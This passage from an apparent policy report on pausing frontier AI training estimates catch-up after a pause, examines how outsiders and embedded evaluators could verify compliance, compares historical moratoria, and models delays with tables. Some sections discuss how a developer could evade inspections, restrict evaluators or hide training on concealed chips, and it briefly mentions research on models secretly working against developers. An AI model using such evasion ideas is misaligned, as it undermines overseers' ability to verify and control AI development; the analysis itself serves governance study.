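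This evidence suggests that a full recovery isn't inevitable, but it doesn't rule one out for AI. Few of the graphs show a technology that was banned and later fully allowed again. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. A moratorium that allowed inference would also preserve much of the demand for chips. I expect some catching up after a ban on large training runs, especially if it lasted only a year or two and everyone knew when it would end. Investors and staff would have little reason to leave, and laboratories could prepare their next runs before the ban ended.

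#### A ceiling that rises

Governments can prevent most of the sudden jump in training compute after a pause by raising the limit in steps. After a one-year pause at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers with enough chips could go straight to about 2.3 × 10²⁷. If the ceiling instead rose 4.5-fold a year, their training compute would stay a year behind the old trend while the ceiling remained, a delay worth about six and a half months of progress. If it rose ninefold a year, they would catch up in about two years. *Cruxes for overhang* recommends either a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of large runs, rather than a ceiling that simply expires. The AI Futures Project likewise treats a full pause as the simplest first step, before governments gradually move to rules that are harder to carry out but better if they work.

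A rising ceiling works only while governments can enforce it. If two countries' agreement collapses because one cheated, both will probably drop every limit at once and use all the chips they have accumulated. A treaty that lets chips pile up therefore becomes more likely to break down over time, and a breakdown would set off a faster race.

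## What outsiders can see of AI development during a pause

Outsiders already see fairly little of AI development, so a moratorium may not make it less visible. Laboratories use their best models for months before the public can, and they rarely announce when a training run begins. A halt to training could narrow the gap between what a company has and what it has shown, as long as the company keeps releasing models. The danger is that if nobody checks compliance, a company could hide a year of progress instead of a couple of months.

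### How much is already hidden

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. It announced the model in April as too dangerous for the public, according to the blog Tech Trenches, and an unauthorised group got access the same day. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, so people outside the company may have spent part of that spring judging AI by models that could manage tasks only half as long as Mythos could. OpenAI has also published mathematical results from an unreleased model.

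The best indication of what the public misses comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the first of its three unreleased models in July. That model was still unreleased more than three months later, when METR published its findings on November 5.

Counting unreleased models changes the estimate of how fast AI is improving. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated its progress at 1.7 times the earlier pace. METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,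 in which AI builds better versions of itself.) Even specialists underestimated the speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial increase.

### Stopping training and delaying releases

People often use "pause" to mean either halting releases or halting training, but the two have opposite effects on what the public can see. A company that keeps training but holds back its releases builds more capable models that the public doesn't see. If it instead stops training and keeps releasing what it has already built, the public's knowledge catches up with what the company has.

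Suppose a company releases each model R months after finishing it. Once a pause has lasted at least R months, the public has everything the company had R months ago. Since then the company has advanced by c × R months of normal progress, where c is the share of its normal pace that it keeps up. So

**unseen progress = c × R**

The release lags in the table are invented, and the c of 0.45 is the earlier estimate for a ceiling on training runs.

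| What the company does | c | R | Unseen progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 1 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Keeps training, holds releases | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Stops larger runs, releases as usual | 0.45 | 2 months | 0.9 months |
| Stops larger runs, holds releases | 0.45 | 6 months | 2.7 months |

Under that ceiling, outsiders would be worse informed than before only if the release lag grew from two months to more than about four and a half. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic is currently postponing pretraining and holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

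A release delay does little to slow the frontier, since the company can use the withheld model for its own research. But it may slow followers. A Chinese laboratory can't train on the outputs of a model it can't access, so withholding a model for four months could add up to four months to the American lead. The gain would be smaller if another American company were selling a similar model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish makes a related argument about research methods. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the company's heavy redactions to METR's report partly by arguing that the details would give others a roadmap for going faster.

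If McCandlish is right, a company can't publish everything to prove that it has slowed down. But it can let a few trusted people look and report what they find, and most proposals for checking a pause depend on some version of this.

The need for revenue limits how long a company can hold back new models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A listed company that stopped releasing models for a year would probably have to report falling sales. Investors could infer from this that releases had stopped, but not whether training had.

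### Whether anyone can check Anthropic's delay

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay to pretraining had happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see when the run begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. WPXI reports that Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, so even a late start would prove little about the original plan.

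Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has the same weakness, because the company decides which work counts as exempt safety research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but the critic points out that he doesn't promise that anyone will verify the waiting period or log which jobs used the new model.

The October 26 share prospectus addresses part of this criticism, because a false statement in it about the delay would carry legal risk. But the disclosure is only one of the risk factors, which fill more than 90 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

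The prospectus is much better evidence that Anthropic decided on a delay than of how long the delay will last. Anthropic wrote only that it had "recently" chosen to wait "for more than a month", without giving a date or an upper limit. The filing gives investors little reason to expect more restraint of this kind. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also reads its business plan as depending on using AI to improve AI.

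Tech Trenches goes too far, though, in claiming that nobody else can audit the training schedule. Since October, six METR researchers have had roughly the same access as Anthropic employees. They could ask for the schedule as it stood before the delay and check what the company's chips were used for in December.

### What evaluators inside a company could confirm

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six people from METR have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can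 require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The start date of a training run doesn't obviously fall into any of the excluded categories.

These terms are better than those for METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. For that study, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it used this right to cut most of the key evidence from a report of about 100 pages. It had also refused a few of METR's requests for data. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

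Confirming a pause should require less secrecy than explaining why research has sped up, which would mean describing methods that rivals want. METR would only have to write that no pretraining run above a certain size took place between two dates, and a rival would learn almost nothing from that about how to build a better model.

METR has also shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. An outsider with only the published report could not have checked that case.

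#### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a specific task. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of these tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A promise to pause would be such a commitment, so none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps it.

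Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

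METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It might notice if that run stopped, but it wouldn't necessarily know if another had started. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and they can have substantive conversations only with employees the company has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask OpenAI to approve more people. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

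Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support the substance of his claim. With this access, the assessors probably could not have confirmed OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September.

#### Who pays and who chooses

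Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from laboratories, though they give it free use of their models.

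Even an evaluator with no financial ties to the company needs its permission. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said such auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" unless companies settle the terms and publish them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A company that wanted to break its own pause could first restrict the evaluators' access. If the evaluators then left, that would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't reveal what the company was doing.

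### What the law requires

Developers have few legal duties to report models they only use internally. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, probably comes closest to imposing a general duty. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It doesn't require companies to report when they start or stop a training run, so no one could use it to confirm a delay like Anthropic's.

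The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will meet the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The duty applies to companies that put models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American laboratory keeps in-house.

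Amodei wants federal law to go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five elements of Amodei's proposal: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace frontier development. Amodei would mostly let states pass stricter rules. But according to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted to Congress some weeks earlier would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that part.

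Under a legal pause, inspectors could demand records that a company would rather withhold, and the company couldn't end their access. Their findings might still not reach the public. Anthropic compares its own scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but American bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential. If lawmakers want the public to know whether companies are complying with a pause, they would have to require regulators to publish at least that conclusion.

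| Arrangement | What outsiders would learn | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Company announcements, product releases, statements to investors | Original plans, actual start dates, unreleased models |
| Pause with evaluators inside | An independent judgement on whether work stopped, if the agreed scope covers it | Redacted evidence, work outside the scope |
| Legal pause with reporting and inspection | Regulators would know which runs took place, and the public whatever the law made them publish | Undeclared sites, confidential findings |

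A pause can also produce new information. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer would pause if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would receive a warning and pause related work. Companies today can keep such a result to themselves for months. The scheme wouldn't necessarily inform the public, but it would give rivals a reason to ask why a developer had stopped.

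### How much a ban could hide

Raymond's worry about secrecy applies most strongly to a ban that relies on self-reporting. A company that ignored such a ban could keep training at full speed in its own data centres and release nothing. After a year, outsiders would be unaware of the last twelve months of progress, compared with two months in the normal case above, where there is no ban.

Serious inspections would limit how much progress a company could hide, because it would have to work on a smaller scale to avoid them. With 100,000 hidden chips, it would advance at about 20 percent of its normal pace, by the earlier estimate, so after a year it would be hiding about 2.4 months of progress. That is little more than the two months by which public knowledge lagged before the pause, although the public would normally see those models eventually, and a secret project might never release any.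 Secrecy on the scale Raymond fears would therefore result mainly from a pause without inspections, at least for companies.

A government project could hide more progress. If a state had concealed as many chips as a leading laboratory uses but couldn't add to them, it would advance at about 0.45 times the normal pace and could hide more than five months of progress in a year. Evaluators inside private companies would have no reason to come across the project. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposed agreement between states because the parties could not rely on trust to rule out such projects.

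## What moratoria in other sciences and in weapons testing did

No government has enforced a moratorium on frontier AI training, so the closest evidence about how one would work comes from other fields. Scientists and governments have halted gene splicing, nuclear tests and several other kinds of work, and in one case economists measured how much research a country lost. Some halts slowed the work, while others mostly moved it to private laboratories, to other countries or, for nuclear tests after 1963, underground.

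### Halts that scientists imposed on themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the signers, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The signers had no power to enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, university researchers kept to it for seven months, until attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

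Nobody seems to have measured how much the recombinant DNA moratorium delayed research. The delay was probably shorter than the seven-month halt itself, because the halt covered only some experiments and scientists could prepare for those while they waited. By 1978, scientists had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin in bacteria.

At about the same time, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme, although in 1972 it had signed the treaty banning such weapons. Josh Thorsteinson, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Western pause did not stop Soviet gene splicing. That is true of the programme as a whole, but it is weak evidence about those seven months, when the main organisation, Biopreparat, had barely started. The programme is better evidence about secrecy, because it came to employ tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments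 learned its size only after one of its directors defected in 1989. Informants can expose a hidden state project, as Scher expects, but in this case it took about 15 years.

Thorsteinson thinks a voluntary halt would be much harder for AI than it was for biology. The biologists of 1975 were a small community, mostly in the United States, who expected to go back to work after Asilomar and had far less to gain by carrying on. The first difference matters less for frontier training than for AI research in general, since only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs. The other two seem right to me.

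Biologists called for restraint again in 2015, after the CRISPR technique had made it easy to alter DNA at a chosen point. Several groups of scientists asked that nobody use it on embryos intended for pregnancy, though laboratory work on embryos continued. That December, an international summit said that starting pregnancies with edited embryos would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

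In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised his own money and forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but none made it public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

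He Jiankui's breach alone produced the outcome that the scientists wanted to prevent, but it didn't start a race. Although a Russian biologist said in 2019 that he wanted to do the same, for years afterwards nobody announced the birth of another gene-edited baby. The experiment also gave other laboratories little that they could use, whereas a developer that secretly trained a better AI model could copy it and use it to help develop the next one. On the other hand, a frontier training run would be much harder to hide than He Jiankui's experiment, which needed only a small laboratory and a cooperative fertility clinic that no inspector would have noticed.

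### Limits on public money

#### Embryonic stem cells

The American limits on stem cell funding are the closest measured test of whether rich institutions make up for a restriction. Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying an embryo. A team in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for research on cell lines that already existed.

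Companies, private donors and state governments could still fund any research they chose. But a scientist who also held federal grants had to keep the privately funded work in a physically separate laboratory. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because of the time and resources this took. The approved lines were of little use for developing treatments because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

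Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect on American research. They counted the papers that cited 16 early papers the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had named as seminal, up to 2007, separating those with a lead address in the United States from the rest. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field also took off in the United States in 1998, but no comparable policy applied to it.

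The American share of almost every science was falling as other countries invested more. In a difference-in-differences design, Furman and colleagues used the trend in RNA interference research to estimate how far the American share of stem cell research would have fallen anyway, and attributed the additional fall to stem cell policy.

| Period | American output compared with what the trend implied |
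|---|---|
| 2001 | 51 percent lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59 percent lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29 percent lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically significant difference |

If papers are a fair measure of progress, the fraction of their pace that American stem cell researchers kept, c, was about 0.4 in the second and third years and about 0.7 after that. These figures are relative to foreign research, so they would overstate the loss if foreign research had sped up in response, but Furman and colleagues found no significant sign that it had.

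The restriction can't explain most of the fall in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. The authors attribute most of the decline to uncertainty. After the election of November 2000, nobody knew what the new administration would allow, and it put on hold the funding applications NIH had already invited. Merely expecting a restriction may therefore have slowed the work.

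Rich universities recovered best. Output fell by about 33 percent on average at the top 25 American research universities and by 46 percent at other American institutions. The leading universities were almost back to the expected level after 2003, while the others had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. State money can't have started the recovery, since the first state grants for research projects came only in December 2005.

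Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad dropped in 2001 and then returned to the expected level, while the number of papers with only American authors fell further. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003, probably because some scientists had switched from human embryonic cells to those fields.

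A later study agrees with Furman and colleagues that American research slowed at first and then caught up. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) reports an early lag but found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010, 34 percent had American authors, the same share as in RNA interference. Only 42 of these papers appeared in the first five years after the discovery, so an average over the whole period reveals almost nothing about the years in which Furman and colleagues found the largest fall.

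Vakili and colleagues also compared countries. Ten, including Germany, Japan and France, restricted the research itself, not just public funding for it. These countries produced 11 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28 percent of papers on other stem cells and 25 percent on RNA interference. Countries with permissive rules produced 54 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, well above their share of the other two fields. National restrictions thus seem to have reduced the work where they applied, and much of it happened elsewhere. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

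Within the United States, the work moved to states that funded it, above all California. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the federal policy had raised total funding by provoking states, companies and philanthropists to step in. That may be true, but by the estimates above, American scientists took several years to publish papers from the work this money funded.

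This case supports Raymond's claim that rich institutions carry on, but contradicts his conclusion that little slows down. Harvard wanted to continue and was allowed to, but its field still lost a few years of momentum. An AI laboratory would need less time to adjust because it already has private money, chips and staff, and a limit on federal grants would hardly affect it. But an enforced ban on training would be much stricter than anything Harvard faced. The experience of Germany and Japan is more relevant to such a ban.

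#### Gain-of-function research

The American government used its control over grants again in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. The government asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily.

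The pause initially halted 21 projects. NIH granted exceptions for ten of them, so almost half could resume before the pause ended in December 2017. Scientists abroad who didn't depend on American grants could continue throughout. NIH also decided in 2016 that the pause didn't apply to a project it partly funded, in which virologists in Wuhan combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. They published the experiments in 2017, and critics still dispute NIH's decision.

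There seems to be no estimate of the delay comparable to the one for stem cells. The pause shows that a moratorium's effect depends heavily on how the forbidden work is defined and who applies the definition. Officials had to predict what an experiment would do to a virus before anyone had done it. A ceiling on training compute is easier to apply, because a developer can calculate a training run's FLOP in advance. Exemptions for AI safety research would raise the same difficulty as the exceptions for virus research, since much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful.

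### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958. They had no treaty or inspectors, though they were negotiating about both in Geneva. France had not joined, and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. The other three did not test for almost three years. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and within two months it had carried out more than 40 tests.

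#### What the two sides did during the halt

American officials tried to work out how long the Soviet Union had been preparing. The CIA's Herbert Scoville gave an estimate at a meeting that November, according to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. He thought Soviet scientists had worked hard on new designs since 1958, the logistics had probably begun in the spring of 1961, and the heavy build-up in the north had probably begun only in July. Most military experts and scientists believed the preparations had taken at least a year, according to Time's *The Atom*.

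These were outsiders' guesses. Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July that the tests would resume. Only Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, openly objected, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would teach the scientists little and would damage international security. If Scoville's dates are right, logistical preparations had begun before most of the scientists heard of the decision.

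Most of this preparation didn't break the moratorium, which covered only explosions. American laboratories went on designing weapons too. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy that the laboratories had exploited the results of their 1958 tests about as far as they could. He said their newest weapons differed from tested designs as much as was prudent, and he expected little further progress in most areas without new tests. Los Alamos also carried out experiments that released little or no nuclear energy. These revealed safety problems in existing weapons, but engineers could fix some of them only after full tests resumed, according to the laboratory's report *Hydronuclear experiments*.

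The value of c began well above zero and fell as the old data ran out. A ban on large training runs that left research alone would probably work similarly. Laboratories would improve what they had for a year or two, then run short of results from new models.

Without inspections, suspicion also grew. Time reported that some American experts thought the Soviet Union had been testing underground throughout the moratorium, though its first known underground test came in October 1961, after it had openly resumed testing.

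#### Who gained

The Soviet Union, which resumed testing first, gained an advantage. In a broadcast published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that 14 of the Soviet tests that autumn had involved weapons of about a megaton or more, bringing the Soviet total for tests of that size to 30. The United States had carried out 20 before the moratorium. By his figures, the Soviet Union went from four behind to ten ahead in two months. Seaborg thought it had caught up in some aspects of hydrogen bomb design and perhaps moved ahead. Kennedy still denied that the series had given it nuclear superiority.

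The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but it wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had begun. Kennedy said that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. In Gan's main example, a leader that took eight months to restart would have only four months left before the follower caught up, too few for either side to trust the agreement even on its first day. A paused AI laboratory could probably restart faster if it had kept its chips and staff busy serving customers.

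Both countries then caught up on testing, carrying out about 175 tests between them in 1962, more than in any other year. Measured by the number of tests, this looks like the kind of overhang that AI Impacts had trouble finding in other technologies, though more tests don't necessarily mean better weapons.

The pressure to resume testing varied between countries, and people who are paid to develop a technology don't always fight a halt. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes nuclear weapons establishments as pushing hard against the moratorium from the start. But Richard Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance in Britain to resume and no strong lobbying by its military or atomic scientists.

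Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union instead signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them fairly easily. They went on testing underground for decades. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow weapons development.

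### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed

Opponents of an AI treaty often point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the treaty's record is the main reason not to copy it. There were five recognised nuclear states when it was ratified, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credits restraint mostly to American power, because allies who trusted the United States to defend them saw less need for their own weapons.

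Of the roughly 190 countries that joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only North Korea went on to build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan also built nuclear weapons, but they never joined, and Israel is widely thought to have built its first before 1968. Counting these three as failures of the treaty makes it look less effective than it was.

Defenders of the treaty reply that today's number of nuclear states should be compared with the number there would have been without it. Nobody knows that number, but contemporaries expected it to be large. In 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility of 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today, and South Africa gave up the weapons it had built. Kennedy was expressing a fear, so the gap between his figure and nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. American guarantees surely account for part of it, as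 Free Beacon says. Both sides accept that something slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagree about which policy did.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an imperfect comparison for AI because it limits how many countries have nuclear weapons, while a moratorium on frontier training would have to limit how good the best model is. The treaty let the first five nuclear states go on improving their weapons. One cheat among 190 members is an excellent record for preventing the spread of a weapon, but it could make a moratorium fail if the cheat was close to the frontier and had enough chips.

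### What separates halts that slowed work from halts that moved it

| Case | Who could do the work | Could outsiders see it? | Other money or places | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | A small research community | Mostly, once published | Few at the time | Scientists complied for seven months |
| Embryo editing for birth | Many laboratories, with a clinic's help | No | Private money | One known researcher broke the norm |
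| Stem cells in the United States | Many universities | Yes, once published | Donors, states, foreign partners | Output fell by half, then recovered |
| Gain-of-function | Specialised virus laboratories | Partly, through grant records | Foreign laboratories | Half the projects stayed paused, work abroad could continue |
| Nuclear tests | Four states | Yes, if large | None | Three states stopped for almost three years |

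Much of the difference between the research cases comes from whether scientists could find other funding and other places to work. Stem cell scientists could turn to donors or to colleagues in Britain and Israel, so withholding federal grants mostly changed where they worked and who paid. AI laboratories depend even less on government grants, because private investors already fund them. A government that wants to slow them has to restrict training directly and expect some of the work to move abroad unless other governments do the same.

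Control over scarce supplies can make up for that. None of the four research halts relied on controlling something that every laboratory needed and only a few firms could make. Frontier AI training depends on such a supply (see the section on secret training), and in this respect it is more like nuclear weapons than biology. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks this dependence on one specific supply chain gives significant leverage to anyone trying to restrain AI.

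The visibility of cheating seems to have mattered most between states. The nuclear powers could maintain a halt to large explosions without inspectors because cheating would soon have become obvious, and the Soviet Union announced its return to testing instead of hiding it. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, worked in laboratories that looked civilian and went undetected for years. A frontier training run is easier to hide than a large nuclear explosion but harder to hide than Biopreparat's work.

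The gain from breaking a moratorium also varies. A biologist who ignored Berg's letter could have won a few months' priority over rivals but damaged his reputation. A superpower that skipped a round of tests feared for its security. With AI, as in Grace's game, the gain depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. A government that thought the risk imaginary would see only the advantage. In that respect, it would have less reason to keep a moratorium than Moscow had in 1961, because nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do.

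The nuclear halt also stopped only the tests and not the preparation for them, a flaw that a ban on large training runs would share. At the meeting in November 1961, Kennedy's advisers couldn't think of a clause to add to the draft test ban that would stop a country from secretly preparing its next series. For AI, preparing for large runs mainly means accumulating chips, which inspectors can count.

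## Estimating the delay from four kinds of moratorium

Halts in other fields don't show how much a moratorium would delay frontier AI, but we can estimate the delay by assuming values for four quantities: the moratorium's length T, the fraction c of normal progress that paused developers still make, the lag L of the best developer still training, and that developer's speed s as a fraction of normal. The delay D is the smaller of two amounts: (1 − c)T, the progress the paused developers give up, and L + (1 − s)T, the lag of the best developer still training plus the progress it loses by running below normal speed.

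The table applies this to four proposals. It is this report's own illustration, not a forecast. T, L and D are in months unless the table gives days.

| Moratorium | T | c | L | s | Delay D | Ahead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company delays pretraining, rival level with it | 1.4 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | None | Rival, by 2–3 days |
| One company delays pretraining, rival two months behind | 1.4 | 0.94 | 2 | 1 | 2–3 days | Paused company |
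| US bans large runs, methods improve fast | 12 | 0.7 | 7 | 1 | 3.6 | United States |
| US bans large runs, central case | 12 | 0.45 | 7 | 1 | 6.6 | United States, barely |
| US bans large runs, methods and China both slow | 12 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.75 | 8.4 | United States |
| US bans capability research, China close behind | 12 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | China |
| US bans capability research, China at full pace | 12 | 0.1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | China, by 3.8 |
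| US bans capability research, China at half pace | 12 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.5 | 10.8 | United States, by 2.2 |
| US and China pause, large hidden project | 60 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 33 | Hidden project |
| US and China pause, central case | 60 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 48 | Hidden project, by 6 |
| US and China pause, small hidden project | 60 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 54 | Level |

### One company delays pretraining by six weeks

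This case resembles Anthropic's delay from November to January. L is zero because the leading American laboratories have kept overtaking one another, and s is 1 because the rivals carried on. The value of c comes from Lifland's estimate that the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by two to three days. The frontier is not delayed, since the rival is where it would have been anyway.

The delay to Anthropic itself is probably longer than two to three days. Lifland's estimate covers only the postponed run and assumes that other research continues. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. Dozens had moved earlier, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. If losing these people lowered c to 0.8, Anthropic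 would fall about eight days behind, but the frontier would not be delayed.

If Anthropic was two months ahead, its pause would delay the frontier by the same two to eight days that the company lost. A longer lead wouldn't increase the delay, because a pause can't delay the frontier by more time than the leader loses.

### American law bans large runs for a year

Here c matters most. Its central value of 0.45 comes from the normal growth of compute and methods, and its range of 0.3 to 0.7 reflects uncertainty about how fast methods improve. Epoch AI puts China's average lag at seven months. A more recent Epoch AI comparison also put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

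In the central case, American laboratories make 5.4 months of normal progress during the year, and Chinese laboratories finish at 5.0 months on the same scale. If c is above about 0.42, the Americans stay ahead and their own research determines the delay. Below that, Chinese laboratories working at full pace take the lead, and the delay stays at seven months however little research the Americans do. The 8.4-month delay in the slow case therefore requires China to slow down too, and that case assumes it slows to three quarters of normal speed.

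Using a single value of c for the whole year hides its decline over that year. Laboratories would first release models they had already finished pretraining, then run short of results from new models. Meanwhile, their AI assistants would remain roughly as capable as they were.

Suppose, using invented values, that c is 0.9 in the first quarter, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the following quarters. The developer makes 2.7 + 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 5.7 months of progress and ends the year 6.3 months behind. After the first quarter it is only nine days behind, and multiplying that by four would give a delay of about five weeks for the whole year. A pause that seems to have no effect in its first three months could therefore still cause a substantial delay by the end of the year.

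### American law bans capability research for a year

Some progress would continue under a ban on all capability research, because safety research sometimes makes models more capable and a few people would cheat. By the earlier estimates, a laboratory with 10,000 hidden chips would progress at less than a tenth of its normal pace, and one with 100,000 at about a fifth. I assume that overall progress under this ban would continue at 0.1 times the normal pace.

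The delay then depends on how fast Chinese developers progress. At full pace, they pass the American developers during the ban, and the frontier is delayed by seven months. At half pace, they don't catch up before the ban ends, and the delay is 10.8 months. They catch up during the ban only if s is above about 0.68.

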